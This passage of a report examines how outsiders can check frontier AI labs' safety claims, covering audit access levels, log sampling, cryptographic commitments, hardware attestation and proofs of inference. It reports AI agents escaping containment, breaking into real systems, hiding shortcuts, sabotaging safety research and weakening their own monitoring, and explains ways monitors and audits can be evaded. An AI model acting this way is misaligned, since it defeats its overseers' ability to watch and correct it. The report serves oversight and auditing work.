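OpenAI's document gives more detail about procedures, including what happens when a model reaches the internet and who reviews the company's decisions. But even complete coverage doesn't show how much misbehaviour the monitors catch, and 日本時事新聞 reports no detection rate for them.

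### How much labs disclose overall

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the 2025 edition added companies and questions, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean individual companies became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and how people use their models and with what effects.

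The index covers much more than safety, so a high score doesn't show that a lab has published its monitor's error rate. A closer reading of the documents is more informative about safety reporting. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because the results depended on internal test systems, large computing budgets or settings that weren't publicly available. Similar practices were common at the other labs.

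A result can also be public but easy to miss. Anthropic's card included tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. According to Simula, the card reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic also did not explicitly tell users that it had added a safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks. An outsider who tested the public model on those tasks could have mistaken the safeguard's effect for a limit of the model.

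### Reasons for secrecy

Security is the best reason to withhold some details. An attacker, or a model trying to avoid detection, could stay just below a monitor's threshold if it knew the exact value. Security engineers usually try to design systems that remain secure even when attackers know how they work, as long as a key stays secret. An AI monitor has no equivalent of a key that the lab can simply change, so it makes sense to keep its instructions private.

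An attacker who knows that a monitor catches 87% of attacks still doesn't know which 13% it misses. OpenAI has published an account of what its own AI agents found when they attacked its containment, including escapes from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to isolate a program) and new routes to the internet. It is hard to see why publishing an overall detection rate would be more dangerous than publishing that account.

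Labs also have trade secrets. A competitor could copy a reward design or a method for selecting training data, and a detailed comparison between an overseer and an unreleased model might reveal how capable the model is. But a competitor would gain little from learning that a lab ran 600 tests or that it trains on its monitor's verdicts.

A newer concern is that models learn about their tests from published documents. Mythos 5.1 came out in September with knowledge up to June, so a report from the spring could easily have been in its training data. Future models may learn the answers if labs publish test questions, or learn what a monitor misses if labs describe it in detail. A lab can remove such documents from its own training data, but it can't make other labs do the same, and an agent with internet access could still look them up. Labs therefore have a good reason to keep most test questions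 private, but they can still publish the type of test, the number of questions and the results.

A lab could therefore publish most of the list with little downside: the exact claim, the models (under code names if necessary), the stage, the type of overseer and what it can generally see, total coverage, whether verdicts affect training, sample sizes, overall error rates, its main assumptions about the model, and changes since the last report. It has better reasons to withhold exact thresholds, the monitor's instructions, test questions and exceptions that an attacker could exploit. It could show these to outside assessors, such as the four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, although their conclusions would depend on how much access they had.

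Labs may also withhold a number because it is embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell whether the reason is embarrassment or security. A lab can reduce this problem by listing each item it has withheld and why. Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report in redacted form, so readers at least know that something is missing.

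## How can outsiders check that the described method is the one in use?

A lab can disclose every detail of a safety method and still run it on only half of its models, or turn it off a week later. Suppose a lab says that a monitor reads every session of its AI agents. To check this, outsiders have to find out whether the monitor exists, covers every session and catches harmful behaviour. The easiest evidence to get, such as a published report, mainly helps show whether the monitor exists.

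### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | Does the monitor exist? | Does it cover every session? | Does it work? | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Only on the lab's word | Only on the lab's word | Only if the lab's own tests are sound | The lab may have changed the system since, or be describing a plan |
| Tests through the public product | Sometimes, if it visibly blocks something | No | Partly, for the attacks that testers try | The lab may treat testers differently from other users |
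| Interviews and internal records | Usually | Partly, if staff know of gaps | Partly, from past incidents | Staff see only part of the system, and the lab picks the documents |
| Logs, code and settings | Yes | Yes, if the logs are complete | Partly, by replaying sessions | Someone may have edited the logs, or the machines may run other code |
| Direct observation of a training run | Yes, for that run | Only for that run | Partly, if observers plant failures | The lab may behave differently while someone watches |
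| Technical proof | Yes | Only for the computing that the lab declares | No | A valid proof can show that a useless monitor ran |

A published document describes the method a lab claims to use. It is useful because outsiders can compare other evidence with it, but it adds little evidence that the lab uses that method.

Outsiders can test a public product by giving the agent a forbidden task and seeing whether anything stops it. The result is often hard to interpret, because an agent that stops may have refused on its own rather than been blocked by the monitor, and the monitor may have flagged a session for someone to read later even if the agent carried on. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that customers of a closed model can't verify which model answered them, at what numerical precision, with what hidden instructions or with how much reasoning. The lab could also monitor testers'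 accounts more strictly than other people's, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran their full pollution controls only then. Public tests also can't cover a lab's internal agents, such as the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

Interviews and internal records can reveal gaps that an outsider wouldn't think to test for. An engineer might mention that the monitor was down for a weekend, or that one team has an exemption. Release checklists and incident reports show whether people followed the rules when they were busy.

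Checking a claim about training may require watching the training itself. If a lab says it never rewards a model for avoiding the monitor's flags, no test of the finished product can confirm this. An observer would have to read the code that calculates the reward, check that the training run uses that code, and look at a sample of the rewards it gives. Even then, the lab might train differently on its next run.

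### How much access an auditor needs

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more won't be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They propose audits based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Access to the AI system itself comes in three depths:

- With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs. For an audit, this should cover several versions of the model, with its safety filters on and off.
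- Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model produces its outputs, such as the scores it gives each possible next word.
- White-box access includes the model's weights and internal activity. The auditor may also be able to modify the model, for example by training it further.

Auditors also need access to the lab itself, including its staff, decision records, incident reports and records of how it uses computing power. The lab can protect its secrets by having auditors work at its offices or on laptops it monitors.

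Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length and cost | Typical access | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or more, $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to one system, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
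| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Gray-box access, samples of logs, safety cases, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, detailed logs, authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring |
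| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | All of the above, records that reveal tampering, inspections at short notice | Unknown ways to cheat, chips that someone compromised before delivery |

An AAL-1 auditor could read about the invented lab's monitor and perhaps see it block a few test sessions, but would have to trust the lab's claim that the monitor reads all the others. At AAL-2, the auditor could look for gaps in samples of the logs and confirm that the system they are examining is the one in use. An AAL-3 auditor could look at any agent the lab runs. An AAL-4 auditor would assume the lab is actively trying to deceive them.

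In January 2026, most outside assessments used only public information and public products. A few recent ones also used some non-public information about a particular system. These reached AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues call "the peak of current practices in AI", but they wouldn't count as audits by the standards of some other industries.

Access has probably improved since then. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become achievable by mid-2026, and GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, reports that the heads of frontier AI companies had committed to hosting outside evaluators with employee-like access. It recommends that these evaluators cover the monitoring of internal agents, work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. This would go well beyond testing a model through its public interface. But evaluators would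 still have to use their access to run tests, a point that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title.

The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, aren't yet feasible because nobody has made the tools they depend on work across a whole lab. At AAL-3, auditors must be able to rule out large undisclosed training runs. This requires compute accounting, which means tracking a lab's computing power closely enough to confirm that the lab used it as described. AAL-3 also requires software that continually checks the models for changes, and logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin. AAL-4 would add secure hardware that reports what it is running, destructive tests on chips to look for tampering, and several audit teams that share no tools or staff. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious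 investment began soon.

### Drawing 300 sessions

An auditor could test the claim that the monitor read every agent session in June by getting a list of the month's sessions, picking 300 at random and asking for the monitor's record of each. Brundage and colleagues recommend randomly sampling logs at the highest levels of assurance, as one safeguard against selective disclosure.

If the monitor skipped 1% of sessions, each draw has a 99% chance of landing on a session that the monitor did read. The chance that all 300 draws do so, and the auditor misses every gap, is:

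0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A lab that skips 1% of its sessions has only about a 5% chance of passing. The total number of sessions barely affects that chance, as long as the total is far larger than 300, so the method is practical even for a lab with millions of sessions.

A lab can pass this check even if the monitor missed some sessions. If the lab ran a million sessions, a 1% gap would be 10,000 unread sessions. To have the same chance of catching a 0.1% gap, the auditor needs about 3,000 draws, and for a 0.01% gap, about 30,000. A program could look up that many records without much trouble.

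Gaps can also be concentrated in one team. If a research team has an exemption and runs 0.1% of all sessions, a random sample of 300 sessions from the whole lab has only a 26% chance of including any of that team's work. The auditor would do better to sample each team separately, because the first session drawn from the exempt team would reveal the gap.

All of this assumes that the list of sessions is complete. Suppose the lab ran a million sessions, but the list omits 50,000 that ran on a separate research system. If the monitor read the other 950,000, an auditor who checked every listed session would find 100% coverage, when the real figure is 95%. To test the list, the auditor needs a record that someone else produced for another purpose, such as a log of when each chip was busy. They could pick chips and times at random, ask what was running, and look for those sessions on the list.

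The method also assumes that nobody can alter the records. If the auditor names 300 sessions and gives the lab a day to respond, the lab could run the monitor on any it had skipped and backdate the results.

Finally, the monitor in use has to be the one the lab tested. The lab might have measured a 95% detection rate with a large model and later switched to a cheaper one. All 300 records would still be there, so counting them wouldn't reveal the switch. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the same problem for evaluators, who can't confirm that the model they tested is the one a company is serving.

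An auditor could rerun the tested monitor on the 300 transcripts and compare its verdicts with the recorded ones, but the results may not match exactly even if the lab is honest. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that a language model's output can change with the software that does the arithmetic, the number of requests it processes together and the order in which it adds numbers. Small rounding differences can change one word, and then every word after it. The auditor therefore has to allow for some disagreement, which could let a dishonest lab go undetected.

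### Committing to a file

A cryptographic commitment fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one. The lab could use hashes to protect its monitoring records as follows:

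1. At the end of each day, the lab hashes every record. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one hash is left, called the root. This structure is a Merkle tree.
2. The lab publishes the root or sends it to the auditor.
3. The auditor picks sessions at random.
4. For each session, the lab hands over the record and the other hashes needed to get from it to the root. For a million records, that is only about 20 hashes.
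5. The auditor recalculates the root. If the lab has altered the record, the result won't match.

The lab must commit to its records before it learns which sessions the auditor will pick. Otherwise, it could prepare those records first. The lab should also commit soon after the sessions end, so that it has little time to fill in gaps.

On the day of the test, the lab can hash the monitor's weights, instructions and thresholds, and an auditor can later check whether the files in use give the same hash. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) compares AI testing with proprietary operating systems, where each component normally has a hash. By contrast, an outsider who reads a lab's safety tests can't confirm that the lab tested the system in use or that the transcript is complete.

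If a settings file contains only a threshold between 0 and 100, an attacker could hash every possible file and find the one that matches the lab's hash. The lab should therefore add a long random string to the file before hashing it, and reveal that string only to the auditor.

A commitment doesn't show that the file is honest, since a lab could write 10,000 false records and commit to them on time. It also doesn't show that the machines are running the file. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a partial check for this, in which the lab commits to all the intermediate numbers that a model calculates while it answers. The checker then asks for a random selection of those numbers and tests whether they are consistent with each other. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full cryptographic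 proof with an older system took 388 seconds. The faster method gives a weaker guarantee because it assumes, roughly, that a different computation would produce recognisably different numbers.

### Asking the hardware

Secure hardware can show which program a machine has loaded. Many processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypt its memory so that even the machine's own operating system can't read it. An auditor elsewhere can then use remote attestation to check what is inside:

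1. When the program starts, the hardware hashes the software that it has loaded.
2. It signs this hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the tested monitor.
4. If both are correct, the auditor can trust that the machine loaded the right program.

If the monitor runs in a protected area, it can sign each record it writes, so the lab can't invent records afterwards. The lab could also set up the servers that run its agents to continue a session only after the monitor has signed for the previous step, so a session that skipped the monitor would stop. The auditor would need attestation for those servers too, or the lab could remove the rule.

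*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the idea to safety tests. An auditor and a regulator first agree on the test program and its questions. The auditor then loads these into a protected area and the company loads its model, both encrypted, so neither has to show its secrets to the other. The hardware signs the result, which goes into a public log. Customers who later query the model also receive the test result and a signed statement that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

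This would solve the evaluator's problem that Pogorelec describes, at least for small models. In 2025 the method couldn't use several graphics processors (GPUs) at once. Brundage and colleagues mention that OpenMined ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but the trial also involved only small systems that weren't in production.

The hardware is improving. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the lack of support for multiple GPUs as the main limitation. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* described machines that protect several GPUs and the connections between them. But a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands of chips, so protecting one machine falls far short of attesting a whole run.

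For training, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) suggests a compromise. A small program in a protected area keeps the model and the random numbers, sends the heavy calculations to ordinary GPUs and redoes a random sample of them. If it redoes 1% of the steps, someone who falsifies 300 steps has about a 95% chance of getting caught, by the same arithmetic as for the sessions. This method was designed for training that protects people's private data, but it could be useful more widely.

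Attestation moves trust from the lab to the chip manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that attestation's strength also depends on how well the manufacturer built the protected area and whether the list of expected hashes is up to date. The auditor also has to check what the hash covers. If the monitor reads its threshold from a separate file after it starts, the lab could change the threshold to a useless value without changing the hash.

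### Proving the computation

With a zero-knowledge proof, a lab can convince an auditor that a particular model gave a particular output without revealing the model's weights. For a monitor, it would work like this:

1. The lab commits to the monitor's weights.
2. It runs the monitor on a session and keeps track of the numbers at every step.
3. It expresses the calculation as an enormous set of equations that hold only if every step is right, and builds a proof that they hold.
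4. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, the session and the monitor's verdict.

The auditor doesn't have to repeat the calculation because random checks can expose a false equation, much as Freivalds' check exposes a wrong matrix product. With enough randomness, a false proof has a negligible chance of passing. Solberg puts the probability of this kind of error at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about 1 in 10³¹.

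Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 44 minutes per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) then introduced FlashProve, a prototype that works on a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token.

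| Tool | Largest model with reported costs | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose proof system, 2025 | 7 billion parameters | 2,646 seconds per token | *DiFR* |
| Commitment with random checks, March 2026 | 7 billion | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 41 to 50 times as long as running the model | Solberg |
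| FlashProve, November 2026 | 400 billion | About 110 tokens per second on one GPU, or 72 to 94 times the cost of running the model | Pogorelec |

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of running a model on secure GPU hardware at under 7% for 8 billion parameters and close to zero for 70 billion. Attestation is therefore the obvious choice for checking everything if the auditor trusts the chip manufacturer, while proofs are more suitable for checking a sample.

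Suppose a monitor uses a fifth as much computing power as the agents it reads. If proving a verdict takes 72 times as much computing as producing it, proving them all would take more than 14 times as much as the agents use. But if the lab commits to all the verdicts and the auditor then picks one in 1,000 for the lab to prove, the extra computing falls to about 1.4% of what the agents use.

The prototypes would still need work before they could do this. FlashProve handles 1,024 tokens at a time and Sable up to 16,384, while an agent working for hours can produce far more. Solberg also points out that a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default. That could be enough for a monitor that answers "flag" or "don't flag" straight away, but if the monitor reasons first, its reasoning would go unchecked. FlashProve also accepts a reply that someone has cut short as if it were complete.

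Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so the current version is meant for models whose weights are already public. Each proof for a 4,096-token sequence is about 135 megabytes, but checking it takes only 19 seconds on one processor core.

Both systems prove the work of a converted model that uses only whole numbers, because exact proofs don't suit ordinary rounded arithmetic. The conversion can change the model's answers. With Sable's main test model, the converted version's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. A lab that uses such a proof should therefore run the converted monitor and test it separately, since its detection rate may differ from the original's. Song proposes avoiding the conversion by allowing a small rounding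 error at each operation. In more than 3.8 million checks across five models, this method never rejected an honest calculation.

The proof software can also have bugs. Anthropic verified FlashProve's design with a computer proof checker. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the verified design and the running code match, and someone has to compare them by hand.

Proofs about training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) handled models with up to 13 billion parameters and took 130.6 seconds for the largest, but only for a challenge of 512 tokens. A frontier model trains on trillions of tokens, so an auditor could check only a tiny sample of the training.

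### Systems that nobody declared

Commitments, attestation and proofs apply only to the computation that a lab presents, so they can't reveal a second system that it never mentioned. A lab could run a perfectly monitored set of agents in one data centre and an unmonitored set in another, and every proof from the first would still be valid. Lui (2026) notes in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that proofs would have to be combined with separate measures to account for undeclared computation.

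These measures have to start from physical hardware, such as chips. If auditors know that a lab owns 100,000 chips and can explain what 97,000 of them were used for, they can ask about the other 3,000. They also have to look for chips the lab rents from other companies, which is harder. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for reporting unaccounted computing power, because an employee may know about a system that isn't in the records.

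Governments would face the same problem if they agreed to limit AI training and wanted to check that nobody was cheating. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training would probably require countries to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites until better tools made it safe to turn the data centres back on.

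A proof also covers only what happens on the computer. It can show that the monitor flagged a session, but not that anyone read the alert. It can't show how many attacks the monitor catches either, so the auditor still needs to test the monitor with planted attacks.

### Why a check expires

An audit describes a system at a particular time. If a lab updates its monitor every two weeks and an audit takes three, the findings will be out of date by the time the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues call one form of this problem configuration drift, where the model stays the same but the system around it changes. The lab might give an agent a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model, and any of these changes could make an earlier result misleading.

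A check on a monitor can become outdated even if the monitor doesn't change. Suppose the monitor caught 95% of planted attacks by version 4.1 of a coding agent. Version 4.2 may write less informative reasoning or be better at hiding what it does, and the same monitor might catch only 70%, even though its hash would still match.

A hash can also change when nothing important has. Correcting a spelling mistake in the monitor's instructions changes the hash as completely as halving the detection threshold would. So a hash reliably shows that a file has changed, but someone has to decide which changes call for a new test. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that experts don't yet agree on this.

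One recommendation is to check each part of a company as often as it tends to change. Auditors might review its management and safety culture once or twice a year. Each new training run, release or serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest, such as the settings of a public product, and alert the auditors when something moves outside the limits they approved.

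Each certificate should also state the conditions under which it is valid, and should lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions no longer hold. For the invented lab, a certificate might cover version 4.1 of the agent and the monitor with the weights, instructions and thresholds tested in May. It would lapse after 90 days, or sooner if the lab changed either model, altered a threshold or exempted a team from monitoring.

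## What have checks on labs' safety methods found so far?

No auditor has yet examined a frontier lab at the two highest AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so what we know comes from labs' own disclosures, a few outside reviews with partial access and some journalism. In many of the known cases, a lab had a sensible safeguard that didn't cover some part of its training, its testing or its contractors' work.

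### Training that touched the written reasoning

Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, but in October 2026 it disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that it had accidentally done so in one training run. It had meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts on its tasks, but the penalty also applied to the written reasoning, so the model could lose reward for mentioning a shortcut.

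After the mistake, the number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the model's own words would therefore have had no evidence of more than one in three shortcuts, up from about one in nine before the mistake.

Google could calculate these shares only because it could detect shortcuts that the model didn't report. A lab that couldn't detect them would have seen only the 61% fall.

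Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake several times. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three cases ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the written reasoning):

- With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic let the training signal depend on the reasoning, apparently because it hadn't made clear whether avoiding this was a priority. METR, the independent research group, helped to clear up what had happened.
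- With Claude Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training samples, mostly near the end of training.
- With Claude Mythos Preview, another error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing.

Anthropic itself disclosed the third case in its April 2026 risk update. In its August report, the company gave a figure of at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a news report on Webull, and said new controls should bring this below 0.1%.

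Redwood Research argues that an error affecting 8% of training episodes should have been easy to find. Someone could have picked 100 episodes at random and read exactly what the reward program received in each. The chance that none of the 100 would contain the error is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. This check works only if the reader knows that the reward program isn't supposed to receive the reasoning. A sample of 100 would also have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error in Opus 4.6.

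For rarer errors, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test. A program changes the reasoning in a sample of episodes, keeps everything else the same and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reasoning is affecting the reward. This test is a good operational definition of "we don't train on the model's reasoning", and any lab that makes the claim could publish the result. Redwood Research guesses that a process to catch most such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up, though it says it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic.

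It is less clear how much damage the errors did. One of the post's contributors thinks Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but that these accidents aren't the main cause. The models may not distinguish sharply between their reasoning and their visible answers, so training on the answers could change both. Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic's risk reports rely little on the written reasoning, and that the company probably takes more care over safeguards that are more important to its argument. That is a fair defence, although Anthropic did rely on written reasoning to estimate how much cheating it had caught in its August study of automated researchers.

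Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding training that shapes its models' reasoning. Redwood based this on the fact that OpenAI's models often describe their intention to misbehave quite openly, and on having heard that people at the company were working hard on the problem. This is encouraging, but much weaker evidence than an inspection of the reward code would be.

### Safeguards that weren't running

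In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors chat with the company's models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a warning.

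Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent through these platforms during the 11 months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from contractors the company had asked to attack the model. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the deliberate attacks, and found no clear misuse.

This is somewhat reassuring, but people read only 92 transcripts, so the conclusion depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low", because its original assessment hadn't considered these platforms.

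In April 2026, Anthropic learned of another problem with contractors from an outside tip. A few of them had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

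An outside company built cybersecurity tests in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet, and Claude got into real companies' systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three such incidents on July 30, 2026.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search by an AI agent had missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August while collecting files to share with METR, and identified a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The new search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

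The second search was far more thorough, and it found all four known incidents again, which was a useful test. But four is a small sample, so the search's true detection rate could still be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence.

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, argued in September 2026 that labs often run models internally without important safeguards. Chan told journalists that models inside labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan thought that missing safeguards and too little adversarial testing were "potentially a factor" in recent incidents, but didn't name a specific incident.

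The companies' own accounts provide better evidence. According to Gioino, OpenAI acknowledged deliberately leaving its safeguards off for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's technical report later showed that its monitoring had missed the agents' behaviour. Anthropic said Claude was running without the classifiers and safety monitoring used on Anthropic's public models when it got into the three companies' systems.

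Both companies have acknowledged the gap, but Anthropic adds that it is standard to switch off cyber safeguards for this kind of test. Switching off refusals makes sense, because testers learn little about how well a model could attack if it refuses to try, but that doesn't explain why a monitor couldn't have watched the test. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic accepted that its operational security had failed. It also blamed the model's motivated reasoning and its willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

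These incidents don't show how often safeguards are missing, because we mostly hear about the internal tests that go wrong. They better support Chan's narrower point that the tests labs publish before a release may not represent the conditions in which they have used the model. The situation may have changed since September. In November, OpenAI said its monitoring covered all output from its frontier models in research and internal use, which would answer much of the criticism if outsiders could confirm it.

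Even when a monitor is running, the AI it watches may tamper with it. Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to hide what they had done and alter the records of their reasoning. In October, OpenAI also described cases in which its agents had weakened their own monitoring. An auditor who relies on a lab's logs therefore has to consider that the AI might have changed them, even if everyone at the lab is honest.

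### What outside reviewers could see

Some checks need no special access. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and limits. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google had promised to publish this kind of information. Google replied that the model had gone through testing before release, but it had also promised to publish the results.

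Outside testers can also learn how a model behaves by running it themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did then. It has since stopped doing so, which suggests that outside testers need to check their own safeguards too.

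To find out what a lab does internally, reviewers need documents and people to question. METR (2025) had both when it reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It read drafts with and without redactions, then asked for more evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review changed as a result, and Anthropic admitted that one problem became clear only because of METR's questions.

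Anthropic (2025) said it redacted some passages in that report because they could have helped people misuse AI, and others because they contained commercial secrets of little benefit to the public. Readers can't judge these reasons without seeing the redacted text, so it matters that someone outside the company could judge them.

METR (2026) assessed the redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6 by considering what kind of information was missing, whether it was important, whether METR agreed with Anthropic's reasons for removing it, and whether Anthropic had balanced those reasons fairly against the public interest. METR had access to the full report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about whether the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough. A good result is weak evidence that a model is safe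 if the tests would probably have missed a dangerous one.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risk from AI that automates AI research, judging that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as they had discussed. METR published both versions of its review with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how its opinion changed during the exchange.

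Reviewers' access to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report varied greatly between sections. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only a report can find weak arguments in it much more easily than false statements. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked its publication, but it did neither, and its feedback led only to small changes.

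METR had far more access for a second review, of the section on automated research, because Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had by July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing information. This is better than a veto because readers can at least tell when something important is missing.

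The evidence left some room for disagreement about the threshold. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It also said that its clearest tests no longer registered improvements.

Anthropic had also rewritten the threshold since February, along with the one for new biological weapons. The biological threshold used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now applies to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company said its models might give attackers significant help but didn't meet the new definition. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi accepts that a lab sometimes has to relax a rule, since otherwise it would never dare to set a strict one. But he thinks labs should need a much better reason than they do now, especially when a model is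 about to cross the threshold.

If a lab moves a threshold between two reports, "not crossed" in the second can't be compared directly with "not crossed" in the first.

Reviewing documents can't establish how well a monitor works, so METR has also attacked labs' monitoring directly. METR's *Updates* summarises two such exercises. In March 2026, a METR employee reported on three weeks spent testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and in October a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same for OpenAI's monitoring. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. One or two people found these in three weeks, so there are probably more, but a list of vulnerabilities isn't enough to work out what share of real misbehaviour the monitors catch.

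A lab's description of such a test also needs checking. Three days after publishing its risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected a passage about adversarial testing of its monitoring. The passage had implied that the testers attacked the whole system, but they had attacked only one key component.

Some outside evaluations still depend on what the lab tells the evaluator, which is weaker evidence than an inspection. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about the model. The checklist was useful because a false answer to a specific question is harder to excuse than a vague assurance. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that the answers made it more confident that its results weren't misleading. METR's Lucas Sato later said that the public version left out details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context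 about an interim report, but that none of this affected the conclusions.

METR extended its work to several companies with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start to operate outside their developers' control. The report states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

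### Do labs act on what outsiders find?

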